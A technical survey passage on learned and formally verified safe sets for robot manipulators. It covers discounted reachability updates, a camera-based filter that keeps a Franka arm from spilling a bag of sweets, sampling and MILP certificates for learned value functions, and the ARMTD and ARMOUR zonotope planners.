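With the original DeepReach value function, the planner did no better than one that ignored the other arm, so DeepReach's good results for vehicles did not carry over to this problem. Most of NeHMO's improvement came from supplying ℓ instead of making the network learn it. Without the symmetry, NeHMO still succeeded in 90 per cent of runs.

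NeHMO took 36 milliseconds on average to compute a plan for two arms, compared with 570 for CHOMP. Because NeHMO was cautious, however, its paths were about 27 per cent longer than CHOMP's in the 2026 version, and with five arms about a quarter of runs ended without a collision but at least one arm had not reached its goal.

The last three rows come from a harder test with a different second arm, a Kinova Gen3. Chen, Kingston and Qureshi chose positions from which two naive arms always collide. When only the UR5 used NeHMO, 39 per cent of runs still ended in a collision. No control can prevent the Kinova from hitting the UR5's fixed base, so this figure is not the rate of false-safe states. It does show how much the low collision rates in the other tests depended on every arm trying to avoid the others. The team also demonstrated the method on two real UR5 arms, without measuring failure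 rates.

### Learning safety values by trial and error

The Kuka and UR5 value functions both rely on equations of motion. There are no practical equations for a bag of sweets, so the value function has to be learned from recorded experience, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, observes the results and improves its estimate of how well each state will turn out. That estimate is usually a sum of future rewards, but for safety it has to be the smallest future margin.

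Let x′ be the state that follows x after one time step under the control u. Without a disturbance, the converged value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

A program can use this equation as an update by repeatedly replacing its estimate at x with the right-hand side. But as with DeepReach's equation, a constant below every margin is also a solution, so a program that starts from such an estimate never changes it.

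Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and the current margin is the final result.

The discount makes the update a contraction. If two estimates differ by at most D at every state, they differ by at most γD after the update. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates shrink any initial error by more than 99 per cent, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 459. The program can therefore start from any guess, as *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) points out. Without the discount, the update is not a contraction, a problem that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*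 (2026) describes.

However, the update now converges to a slightly different function. Take the single joint at 0.09 rad from its stop, moving towards it at 1 rad/s. Under full braking at 5 rad/s², it is 0.015 rad from the stop after 0.1 seconds, and after 0.2 seconds it comes to rest 0.01 rad beyond it. The true value is −0.01 at all three states. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are

- −0.01 at the last state, since the joint can only move back from there
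- 0.1 × 0.015 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.0075 one step earlier
- 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × (−0.0075) = +0.00225 at the start.

The starting state is false-safe because its value is positive although the joint is certain to hit its stop. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.0088, which has the correct sign.

The shift is larger when failure is further away. A joint moving at 2 rad/s needs 0.4 rad to brake to rest. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this speed counts as safe under the discounted value down to 0.33 rad from the stop for γ = 0.9 and 0.393 rad for γ = 0.99. The error always overstates safety, because the update mixes in the current margin, which is never smaller than the true value. Programs therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training, which reduces the shift but weakens the contraction.

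### Work on the discount in 2026

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the boundary in place by discounting each future margin according to how far ahead it lies. In its simplest form, their update is

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), γ max over u of V(x′) }.

Multiplying a negative margin by a positive number leaves it negative. In the joint example with γ = 0.9, the values are −0.01, −0.009 and −0.0081, so all three states are correctly classified as unsafe. This kind of update is also provably a contraction.

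When the horizon is unlimited, the discounted margins along a safe trajectory shrink towards zero, so the form gives every safe state the value zero, however far it is from danger. A small error in a neural network can then change the value's sign. El-Hajj and colleagues tested the update on a system with the dynamics of the single joint and on a car at constant speed. For the car, the learned boundary closely matched that of a grid solver. They leave open whether training still converges in general when a neural network has to fit the values after each update.

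*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that each update carries information about a failure back by only one time step. The method follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, 100 on average in the main setting, and takes the worst margin along the way. It sometimes also includes the network's estimate for the state at the end, but does so less often for longer trajectories. The update remains a contraction, and the average number of steps, a separate parameter, controls how close the result is to the true value. The method evaluates a given controller and does not search for the safest one.

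Tests of the new method used a Unitree G1 humanoid. In simulation on flat ground, the new method classified as safe 0.2 per cent of the states from which the robot later failed, compared with 49 per cent for the one-step discounted update. When people threw balls at a real G1, the figures were 31 and 72 per cent. A one-step version without Fisac and colleagues' discount did almost as badly in the flat-ground simulation, at 47 per cent, so the boundary shift caused by the discount was not the main problem. All methods were trained for only 2,000 steps, and longer training might have helped the one-step versions.

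Learning over a limited horizon, starting from known values at its end, also avoids the problem. The gradient-free method of Feng and colleagues, described in the previous section, does this and so needs no discount.

### A bag of sweets seen through cameras

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used the discounted update to stop a seven-joint Franka arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The cameras cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag, and nobody has a usable model of how they move. The method replaces the missing state and equations with learned ones:

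1. A network turns the images from two cameras into a latent state z, a list of 98,304 numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the arm's action. Together they form a world model.
2. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give positive values to safe images and negative values to failures. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images by hand, marking as failures those in which a spill was visible.
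3. The discounted update runs on trajectories that the world model predicts, so this stage requires no further spills on the real robot. It produces both V and a controller that tries to keep V high.
4. Fifteen times a second, the safety filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V is above 0.3 there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

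The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150.

The labels mark only spills that have already happened, so the value function V must learn which earlier states lead to one. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen.

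Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on images of a simulated car near an obstacle, a problem with three state variables, and checked the results against a grid solution taken as correct. The value function V wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. The states wrongly classified as safe were about 1.4 per cent of the truly unsafe ones. Although the value function was fairly accurate, the safe controller failed from 10 of 250 starting states that were truly safe.

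For the hardware test, they needed a controller that would often spill. They trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a seal inside the opening kept the sweets from falling out. They then compared 15 successful grasps with and without the filter:

- Without the filter, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag.
- With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs. Three of these spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24 per cent of the bag.

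The filter also has to avoid interfering with good actions. A second controller, trained on safe demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. In the simulated block task, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 per cent over 50 runs without preventing any run from finishing. At its strictest setting, a competing method that estimates the probability of failure had a 22 per cent failure rate but left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

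The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The image network probably recognised them as similar bags, but the world model's training data did not include how they move. Nakamura and colleagues stress that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and that their implementation offers no formal assurance.

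Later work addresses several of these limitations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with world models whose training data do not include the failures to be avoided. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new failure set with an image while the robot is running, without retraining the value function. A calibrated threshold determines how similar a state must be to that image to count as a failure.

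*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) returns to the bag-lifting task and replaces the abrupt switch to the safe controller with a smoother correction. This requires the filter to compare many possible actions. Running more than 50 of them through the world model used up the memory of a 48 GB graphics card, whereas a network that estimates each action's value directly can compare thousands in 10 milliseconds. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach beyond arms, to a walking Unitree G1 with a camera and a laser scanner.

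### How far the three cases can be compared

| | Kuka with coffee | NeHMO, two arms | Bag of Skittles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 6 angles and 6 velocities | 6 angles per arm | 98,304 numbers from images |
| Motion model | Torques and equations of motion | Joint velocities, no inertia | Learned from 1,300 trajectories |
| Failure | Hand inside a cylinder | Arms touch | Visible spill |
| Worst case considered | None | Any motion of the other arm | None |
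| Test | 15 simulated runs | 100 simulated runs | 15 real runs |
| Failures without the value function | 12 of 15 | 34 of 100 | 11 of 15 |
| Failures with it | 4 of 15 | 2 of 100 | 4 of 15 |

The methods cannot be ranked by their failure rates because their baselines are so different. The Kuka baseline already avoided obstacles within its short plan, the naive UR5 planner ignored the other arm, and the Skittles controller had learned a dangerous way to lift the bag. The Kuka figures also count every unsuccessful run as a failure, whereas the UR5 figures count only collisions.

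The number of state variables is not a good measure of difficulty either. Of the three models, only the Kuka's includes the momentum and joint coupling that make a torque-driven arm hard to analyse, and only NeHMO's allows for an opponent. The Skittles task has by far the largest state, but most of its variables describe what the scene looks like, and the value function has to be accurate only for the kinds of scene that the cameras recorded.

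The tests also differ in which errors they could reveal. In the simulations, the Kuka and UR5 arms moved as their models assumed, so the results don't show the effects of friction, delays or an unknown payload. The Skittles runs included all the errors of the real system, but used only one type of bag and one filter threshold. In all three cases, a run could have failed because the value function was wrong, the controller was poor or no control would have succeeded from the starting state.

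## What can be certified about a learned safe set

The failure counts in the previous section describe particular test runs. An engineer who wants to rely on a learned safe set also needs to know about the states that nobody has tested. Three statements about such a set sound alike but differ greatly in strength:

- Every state in the set is safe.
- A state drawn at random from the set is safe with at least a given probability, such as 99.9 per cent.
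- No failure occurred in the tests.

A test without failures covers only the states tested. If those states were drawn independently at random, the test also puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound is loose when there are few runs. For example, 100 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 per cent.

A random state in a learned set can be very likely to be safe even if the set contains a large dangerous region. For example, a three-joint arm's learned set might fill half of its state space but include a box of unsafe states because the network overlooked a post. If the box covers 90 degrees of each joint's 360-degree range and 5 rad/s of each joint's 20 rad/s velocity range, it spans a quarter of the range of each of the six variables. It then fills 1/4,096 of the state space and about 0.05 per cent of the learned set, so a random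 state in the set is safe with a probability of 99.95 per cent. But an arm that repeatedly reaches into a bin next to the post may enter the box on every cycle. With more variables, a box that fills the same fraction of the state space is wider, and with twelve it spans half of every range.

### Certificates from random samples

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, check a learned value function against its own controller. From a state x, they simulate the controller that follows the gradient of the learned value V_θ and record the smallest margin along the way, J(x). The learned controller cannot do better than the best possible one, so J(x) never exceeds the true value V(x). If the simulated run avoids failure, the state is safe in the model. If the run fails, the method treats the state as unsafe, even though a better controller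 might have succeeded.

The correction raises the threshold for safety from zero to δ, the highest learned value of any state from which the simulated run fails. Every state with V_θ(x) > δ is then safe. Finding δ exactly would require a search over all states, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Draw N independent random states from the current set.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
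3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and return to the first step with new samples.
4. If no run fails, stop.

In their tests, this took three or four rounds.

The guarantee comes from the last round. Suppose that more than a share ε of the states in the final set led to failure. Each draw would miss them with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N draws would miss them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. So if N is large enough that

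(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β,

a round without failures shows, with confidence 1 − β, that the unsafe share is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, N must be at least 23.026/0.0010005, or about 23,000. (Each round has its own chance of up to β of passing a bad set, so after four rounds the total is at most 4β, which is still negligible.)

β is the chance that the sample was misleading, and ε is the share of unsafe states that may remain even if it was not. Lowering β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the required number of runs, N, by only 60 per cent, to about 37,000, while halving ε doubles N. Lin and Bansal used a looser formula in 2022, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 75,683 runs for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, about twice as many as necessary.

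The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a certificate for a six-joint arm takes no more runs than one for a single joint, although each run takes longer to simulate. The certificate limits only the total share of unsafe states. The curse of dimensionality still applies to finding a particular small region, which takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose the learned set fills the whole state space and a box spans a tenth of each variable's range. Hitting that box with the same confidence takes 23 million runs with six variables and 23 trillion with twelve.

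### Allowing for outliers

A large error in the learned value at a single state can raise δ enough to remove much of the set. Suppose the network has learned V_θ = r − v²/12 for the single joint, as if the joint could brake at 6 rad/s² instead of 5, and speeds go up to 3.5 rad/s. The failing state with the highest learned value is 1.225 rad from the stop at 3.5 rad/s, where V_θ is 0.204. Setting δ to 0.204 limits the speed at 0.4 rad from the stop to 1.53 rad/s, although 2 rad/s is safe. Because the same δ applies at every state, the error at high speed also lowers the limit at low speed.

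Lin and Bansal saw this effect when they deliberately stopped training a network early for a car avoiding a disc. The network's errors were concentrated at one heading, but the correction enlarged the unsafe set at all headings. They then trained a second network to predict where the errors were, divided the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, which enlarged the certified set by 35 per cent.

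Their later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allows some failures to remain. If k of N runs from a given set fail, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly ε. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, about 47,000 runs leave room for ten failures. By the same formula, the 20 or so violations that Lunardi and colleagues found among 100,000 states of the Z1's four-joint set support a bound of about 0.065 per cent, for states drawn the way they drew them.

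For three cars avoiding one another, allowing some failures in the certified set made it much larger and only slightly weakened the guarantee. The part of the learned set with no failures covered 56 per cent of the state space at a safety level of 99.999 per cent. With the same number of simulations, the set that could contain some failures covered 81 per cent at 99.974 per cent.

The paper derives this bound both by scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint on infinitely many cases with the same constraint on a random sample, and by conformal prediction, which attaches error rates to predictions by comparing each new case with a calibration sample. In the conformal version, the next random state is safe with a probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible calibration samples. For 23,000 runs without a failure, this is 99.996 per cent. It is higher than the scenario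 bound of 99.9 per cent because it is an average, whereas the scenario bound has to hold for nearly all samples. At the same confidence level, the two methods give the same formula, so using both adds no evidence.

The paper also retrains the value network on the simulated outcomes J(x), weighting cautious errors a thousandth as much as dangerous ones, and then certifies the result with new samples. The table combines results from both papers. The 2022 figures use ε = 0.001, the certified shares use ε = 0.0001, and both use β = 10⁻¹⁶.

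| System | State variables | Share of learned set lost (2022) | Failures in a million further runs (2022) | Certified share of state space | Certified share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a disc | 3 | 0% | 32 | – | – |
| Car reaching a disc | 3 | 10% | – | – | – |
| Rocket landing | 6 | – | 5 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | – | – | 0% | 19% |
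| Three cars | 9 | 26% | 5 | 78.2% | 80.0% |

The fourth column shows that certified sets contain states from which the controller fails, though the failure rates are far below the permitted 0.1 per cent. Retraining helped most for the rocket with no-go zones, where the original value function was worst.

### What the bound depends on

The bound applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, but a working robot does not visit its safe set uniformly. If states in some region are 50 times as likely in use as in the samples, a bound of 0.1 per cent allows a failure rate of up to 5 per cent from that region alone.

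A safety filter makes the mismatch worse. The samples come from the whole set, but the filter switches to the learned controller only at the set's edge, where a small error in V_θ is enough to misclassify a state. An engineer could run the nominal controller in simulation, record the states in which the filter takes over, and draw the samples from those. The certificate would then match the robot's use more closely, but it would hold only for that nominal controller and task.

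The bound also applies only to the controller used in the simulations. In the driving task with the stranded car, Feng and colleagues certified their entire region of interest at a 99 per cent safety level, and 286 of 100,000 simulated runs from that region failed. The certificate is still correct, because this many failures support a bound of about 0.4 per cent, below the 1 per cent it allows. All the starting states were safe, so the learned controls caused the failures. An engineer who replaces the controller after certification, even with one that performs better on average, has to run the simulations again.

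Finally, all the runs are simulated and last for a fixed time. Both papers by Lin and Bansal use models without disturbances and leave the worst case to future work. Adding a learned opponent to the simulation would not establish worst-case safety, because a robot that survives it may fail against a stronger opponent. Friction, delays and an unknown payload affect the bound only if the simulator includes them.

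### Proving safety for every state

A guarantee for every state requires reasoning about the network's formula instead of its output at samples. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove two conditions for a given controller. Let x′ be the state that follows x after one time step:

- If V_θ(x) > 0, then ℓ(x) > 0.
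- If V_θ(x) > 0, then V_θ(x′) > 0.

The first condition ensures that no state in the set is a failure, and the second keeps the robot in the set from each step to the next. Together they prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely. V_θ need not be an accurate value function, because only its sign matters.

A set can contain only safe states and still fail the formal test. One example is the overcautious set learned for the single joint in the section on the six-joint arm. A sampling certificate with full braking as the controller would accept this set, but the formal test would reject it because the joint can leave the set even under full braking.

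The proof relies on ReLU networks, whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Suppose that a unit's input a always lies between −2 and 3. Its output z is then fixed by the linear inequalities

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ 3s, z ≤ a + 2(1 − s),

where s is either 0 or 1. If s is 0, the unit is off and z = 0. If s is 1, it is on and z = a. Writing every unit this way turns the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere in the state space under study.

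Verification takes longer for larger networks because each unit can be on or off. A network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ patterns, each with its own linear formula, so 20 units allow about a million and 60 units about 10¹⁸. The solver can discard many patterns together, and a unit whose input never changes sign adds no patterns. Even so, a relatively small value network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours to verify. The second condition is harder to verify because its program contains the value network twice, for x and x′, as well as the controller and the dynamics. This method does not apply to the usual DeepReach network because its 1,536 units compute sines.

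Yang and colleagues therefore train networks that are easier to verify. Their training adds a penalty when nearby states activate different units, which reduces the number of linear pieces. It also searches along the edge of the set for counterexamples and corrects the network there, before the slow solver looks for any that remain. These corrections tend to shrink the set, sometimes to nothing, so the training also adds back states that satisfy the constraints and enter the set in one step.

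The method produced verified sets for all nine test problems, which have two to six state variables and include a robot arm. It may still fail on a given six-variable arm. The paper states that the corrections may never remove all the counterexamples, the solver may run out of time, or the set may vanish. The proof also assumes that there are no disturbances and that the dynamics, controller and constraints are piecewise linear. An arm's equations of motion contain sines, cosines and products of velocities, so a piecewise linear network has to approximate them. The proof then holds for that network, and an engineer still has to bound the difference between the network and the arm.

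### Training towards the cautious side

Larger networks are too large to verify formally, but they can be trained so that their errors are mostly harmless. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) does this by learning a subsolution, as ConDR also proposes. A subsolution has no false-safe states because it never exceeds the margin ℓ and, wherever it is positive, some control keeps it from decreasing.

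The network's structure takes care of the first requirement. With τ seconds remaining, its output is

V_θ = ℓ(x) − τ · ln(1 + eᵍ),

where g is a number that the network computes. The logarithm is always positive, so V_θ cannot exceed ℓ, apart from a small effect of smoothing ℓ where obstacles meet. The second requirement enters the loss as a penalty, while another term rewards high values and thus a large safe set.

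For the single joint, the candidate functions are r − v²/(2b), where b is the assumed braking rate. The reward increases with b, but the penalty applies once b exceeds the true rate of 5 rad/s². Training therefore approaches the true value from below, which is the safe side.

Ordinary training on the equation has no such bias. Jang and Xiao prove that for problems without disturbances, a continuous function with bounded slopes that has the right terminal values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true value, so any error is optimistic. These errors arise because the function can bend the wrong way at kinks, where random samples almost never fall. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, so they err in both directions.

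The network also takes the positions of nearby obstacles as inputs, so a robot can use it in a new scene without retraining. For a car with three state variables, the network was compared with a grid solution in twelve kinds of scene. In nine of them, it recovered 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the true safe set, with no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance and no collisions in simulation. Each of the six competing methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one of these nine. In the other three, more than six obstacles could be close to the car at once, and the network had to merge some of them into larger discs. One of these three contained 784 false-safe grid points, all with merged discs larger than any in training, so a simple check on the inputs would have flagged them.

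A second test used a quadrotor with ten state variables flying for one second among spheres, between a floor and a ceiling. No grid solution exists for this system, so the reference set consists of the states from which at least one of 1,027 trial control sequences avoids every obstacle. The true safe set may be larger. In the table, the first figure is the share of these reference states that a method classified as safe, and the second is the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

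| Method | Few spheres | Many spheres | Large room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Xiao | 99.5%, 0.004% | 79.3%, 0.16% | 96.4%, 0.025% |
| One network for all scenes, trained on the equation | 99.8%, 0.05% | 99.0%, 0.60% | 97.8%, 0.18% |
| DeepReach, trained for each scene | 100%, 0.10% | 99.7%, 0.29% | 99.8%, 13.2% |

The cautious network had the fewest collisions in every setting, but where there were many spheres it classified a fifth of the states in the reference set as unsafe. DeepReach's collision rate of 13.2 per cent is mostly due to its controller, since fewer than 1 per cent of the states it classified as safe lay outside the reference set.

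A lower collision rate did not always lead to a larger certified set. When Jang and Xiao applied Lin and Bansal's correction, their network kept 78 per cent of all states in the large room, compared with 69 per cent for the single network trained on the equation. But their network kept less than the single network with few spheres (89 per cent compared with 92) and with many spheres (50 per cent compared with 61). The correction depends on the highest learned value among the failures, so a few failures with high values can shrink the certified set more than many with low values.

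This method's safety has been observed but not proved. The theorem about subsolutions is proved, but the network meets the theorem's second requirement only approximately. In the car problem, the network violated this requirement at about 0.08 per cent of two million new test points. The paper states that "no formal soundness is asserted" and lists formal verification of the requirement as future work.

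### Repairing a value function during operation

Checking the network's result with a grid solver makes a proof possible again. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) copy an approximate value function onto a grid and correct it there, if necessary while the robot is running. If the approximation is good, this takes fewer steps than an ordinary solver, which starts from the margin ℓ.

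Their faster method, HJ-Patch, changes the value only where it is too high. At each active grid point it applies

V_new = V + Δt · min{0, H},

where H is the rate at which V changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. The active points are at first those near the edge of the safe set. After each step, the method keeps the points whose value has fallen, adds their neighbours and drops any that are no longer near the edge. It stops when none are left.

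Under the joint's optimistic value r − v²/12, the false-safe state at 0.4 rad and 2.1 rad/s has a value of 0.0325, and H is −0.35 there. One 0.1-second step lowers the value to −0.0025, which removes the state from the set.

HJ-Patch can only lower values, so no step adds an unsafe state to the set. Tonkens and colleagues prove that if the process converges, the result is the largest control-invariant set inside the original one, up to the accuracy of the grid. HJ-Patch cannot recover safe states that the original set left out. Their other method, RefineCBF, can also enlarge the set, but it updates the whole grid and may temporarily add unsafe states. A variant avoids this by first shrinking the set until it is safe, then letting it grow.

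These proofs assume that the surroundings do not change during the correction. When a new obstacle appears, the robot may be in a state that the obstacle makes unsafe, and Tonkens and colleagues say that its safety is then not guaranteed. Their evidence for this situation is experimental. In simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered obstacles on its way to a goal. It avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs using HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay may explain the tenth. RefineCBF was fast enough only on a graphics card. Recomputing the value function from scratch led to collisions, as did combining separately computed functions for each obstacle. The value function typically changed one to three times a second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 0.3 to 1 metre before the next correction. They also demonstrated the methods on real ground robots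 and a quadcopter, with unforeseen obstacles and wind.

For an arm, the size of the grid is again the difficulty. HJ-Patch saves computing time by updating fewer grid points, but for a three-joint arm with 31 points per axis, a layer four points thick along the edge of the safe set could still contain more than 100 million points. HJ-Patch also has to store the whole grid, so it cannot repair a learned value function of twelve state variables, such as the Kuka's.

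## A seven-joint arm with a proof and no learned set

Yang and colleagues verified learned sets for systems with at most six state variables, half as many as a six-joint arm has. An arm can do without such a set if every motion it starts has already been proved safe and ends at rest. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) presents ARMTD, a planner built on this principle. Its successor, ARMOUR, has a safety proof for a torque-driven arm with seven joints, and therefore fourteen state variables.

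Both planners compute a forward reachable set, which contains every place the arm could occupy during the motions being considered. They need it only for the next second and only from the arm's current state.

### Plans that end in a stop

Every half second, ARMTD chooses a constant acceleration k for each joint. The joint accelerates at this rate for 0.5 seconds and then brakes evenly to rest over another 0.5 seconds. While the arm carries out the first half of the plan, the planner searches for the next one. If it finds a safe plan in time, that plan replaces the braking half. Otherwise the arm finishes braking and waits. Every ARMTD plan therefore includes a stopping trajectory, whereas the MPC controllers for the Z1 compute one only when their plans run out.

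If the arm starts at rest and clear of obstacles, it stays safe, because it either finishes a plan that is safe up to its final stop or switches to another such plan halfway through.

The difficult part is proving that a plan is safe at every moment. Many planners check the arm's position only at separate instants, so they can miss a thin obstacle that the arm passes through between checks. ARMTD divides the plan into 100 intervals of 0.01 seconds and computes a set for each interval that contains all the space the arm might occupy during it.

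### Zonotopes, with one joint

These sets are built from zonotopes. A zonotope has the form

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : every βᵢ is between −1 and 1 }.

A zonotope contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre c and adding the vectors gᵢ, called generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient βᵢ. In a plane, two generators give a parallelogram. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can record that several parts of a set depend on the same quantity.

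Suppose a joint starts at rest with its one-metre link horizontal, and k can be anything from −1 to 1 rad/s². During the first half of the plan, the joint's angle is q = ½kt². To keep the numbers simple, take a longer interval than ARMTD uses, from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. Any time in it can be written as t = 0.45 + 0.05x, with x between −1 and 1, which gives

q = 0.10125k + 0.0225kx + 0.00125kx².

This is a polynomial zonotope with the coefficients k and x. Fixing k, which Holmes and colleagues call slicing, gives the part of the set that belongs to one plan. For k = 0.8, the formula becomes 0.081 + 0.018x + 0.001x². Adding and subtracting the maximum sizes of the last two terms gives a range of 0.062 to 0.100 rad, while the true range is 0.064 to 0.100 rad. An ordinary zonotope cannot express the products kx and kx², so it needs a separate coefficient for each. The last two terms then no longer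 shrink with k, and the range widens to 0.057 to 0.105 rad.

To find the height of the link's tip, the planner approximates the sine of q with a Taylor polynomial and adds the largest possible error as another generator. For these small angles, the height in metres equals q to within 0.4 millimetres.

Suppose a bar sits 12 centimetres above the tip. With k = 0.8, the tip is still below the bar after half a second, but the joint would come to rest at 0.25k = 0.2 rad, with the tip 20 centimetres up. The sets for later intervals overlap the bar, so the planner rejects this plan. It can accept accelerations up to about 0.48 rad/s².

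### From one joint to the whole arm

The hand's position depends on a product of rotation matrices, one for each joint. ARMTD computes the sets for single joints in advance. Each takes about a second because it involves only four variables: the cosine and sine of the angle, the starting velocity and the acceleration. Holmes and colleagues computed 400 of them, each for a narrow range of starting velocities. While the arm moves, the planner selects the right set for each joint, converts it into a set of rotation matrices and multiplies these sets along the arm. Every operation is either exact or enlarges the result, so the final sets are certain to contain the arm.

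Each joint can be treated separately because the plan prescribes its angle over time. The coupling between joints that prevents an arm's dynamics from being split up affects only the torques needed to follow the plan.

Multiplying the sets also multiplies the number of generators. If a link's shape takes two vectors and each joint's rotation takes ten matrices, the set for the last link of a seven-joint arm would need 20 million vectors. ARMTD avoids this growth by keeping a fixed number of the largest generators after each multiplication and enclosing the rest in a box. This makes the set somewhat too large, and the box doesn't shrink when the planner fixes the accelerations. Adding joints therefore restricts the arm's movement somewhat, but doesn't make the computation time grow exponentially.

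Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, measured how ARMTD's planning time grows with the number of joints on simulated planar arms. The average was 0.034 seconds with two joints, 0.108 with six and 0.417 with ten, or about twelve times as long for five times as many joints. On a grid with 51 points per axis, going from two joints to ten would multiply the number of points by about 2 × 10²⁷.

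To choose the accelerations, the planner enlarges the obstacle by the part of each link's set that slicing cannot reduce. The rest of the link's set becomes a single point once the accelerations are fixed, and the plan is safe if this point is outside the enlarged obstacle. The point's position is a polynomial in the accelerations, so an optimiser can differentiate it and search for the plan that ends closest to the next waypoint. The waypoints come from a separate path planner, which does not have to be safe.

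### Uncertain masses and tracking errors

ARMTD's proof assumes that the joints follow the planned angles exactly, but the published settings do not ensure that they can. A joint may move at up to π rad/s, and stopping from that speed in half a second requires a deceleration of 2π rad/s², six times the stated acceleration limit. The planner applies that limit to the first half of the plan but not to the braking.

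Michaux, Holmes and colleagues removed both weaknesses with ARMOUR (*Can't Touch This*, 2023; published in a journal in 2025). ARMOUR assumes that each link's mass and inertia lie within known intervals, and checks the torques for the whole plan, including braking.

Its controller limits how far the arm can stray from the plan. Let e be the planned joint angles minus the actual ones, and let

r = ė + Ke,

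where K is a positive gain. The controller first computes the torques that would be right for its best estimate of the masses. It then uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to find the largest torque error that the true masses could cause. Finally, it adds a corrective torque that depends on the quantity

E = ½ rᵀM(q)r,

where M(q) is the mass matrix. The correction can be zero while E is small, but as E approaches a chosen limit E_max, it becomes strong enough to outweigh the largest possible torque error. E therefore never exceeds E_max. If σ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of M(q), it follows that

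‖r‖ ≤ ε, with ε = √(2E_max/σ).

The definition of r rearranges to ė = r − Ke. Once a joint's error reaches ε/K, Ke is at least as large as r can be, so the error cannot grow further. In the simulations, E_max was 0.01, σ about 5.1 and K 5, which limits the error to 0.0125 rad, or 1.25 centimetres one metre from the joint. In the example with the bar, an error of this size lowers the highest acceptable acceleration from 0.48 to 0.43 rad/s².

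Each new plan starts from the state the old plan prescribed, not the arm's measured state, so the bound carries over from plan to plan. ARMOUR adds the error to the joint angles as another generator. It also computes the set of all torques the controller might need and rejects the plan if any exceeds a motor's limit.

Giusti, Liu and Althoff, in *Interval-Arithmetic-Based Robust Control of Fully-Actuated Mechanical Systems*, had already used interval arithmetic to find the worst torque error. Their guarantee covers the error that remains after the controller settles, but a planner needs a bound that holds from the start. In simulations with up to 30 per cent uncertainty in mass and inertia, ARMOUR's controller also reached the same final accuracy as theirs with smaller corrective torques.

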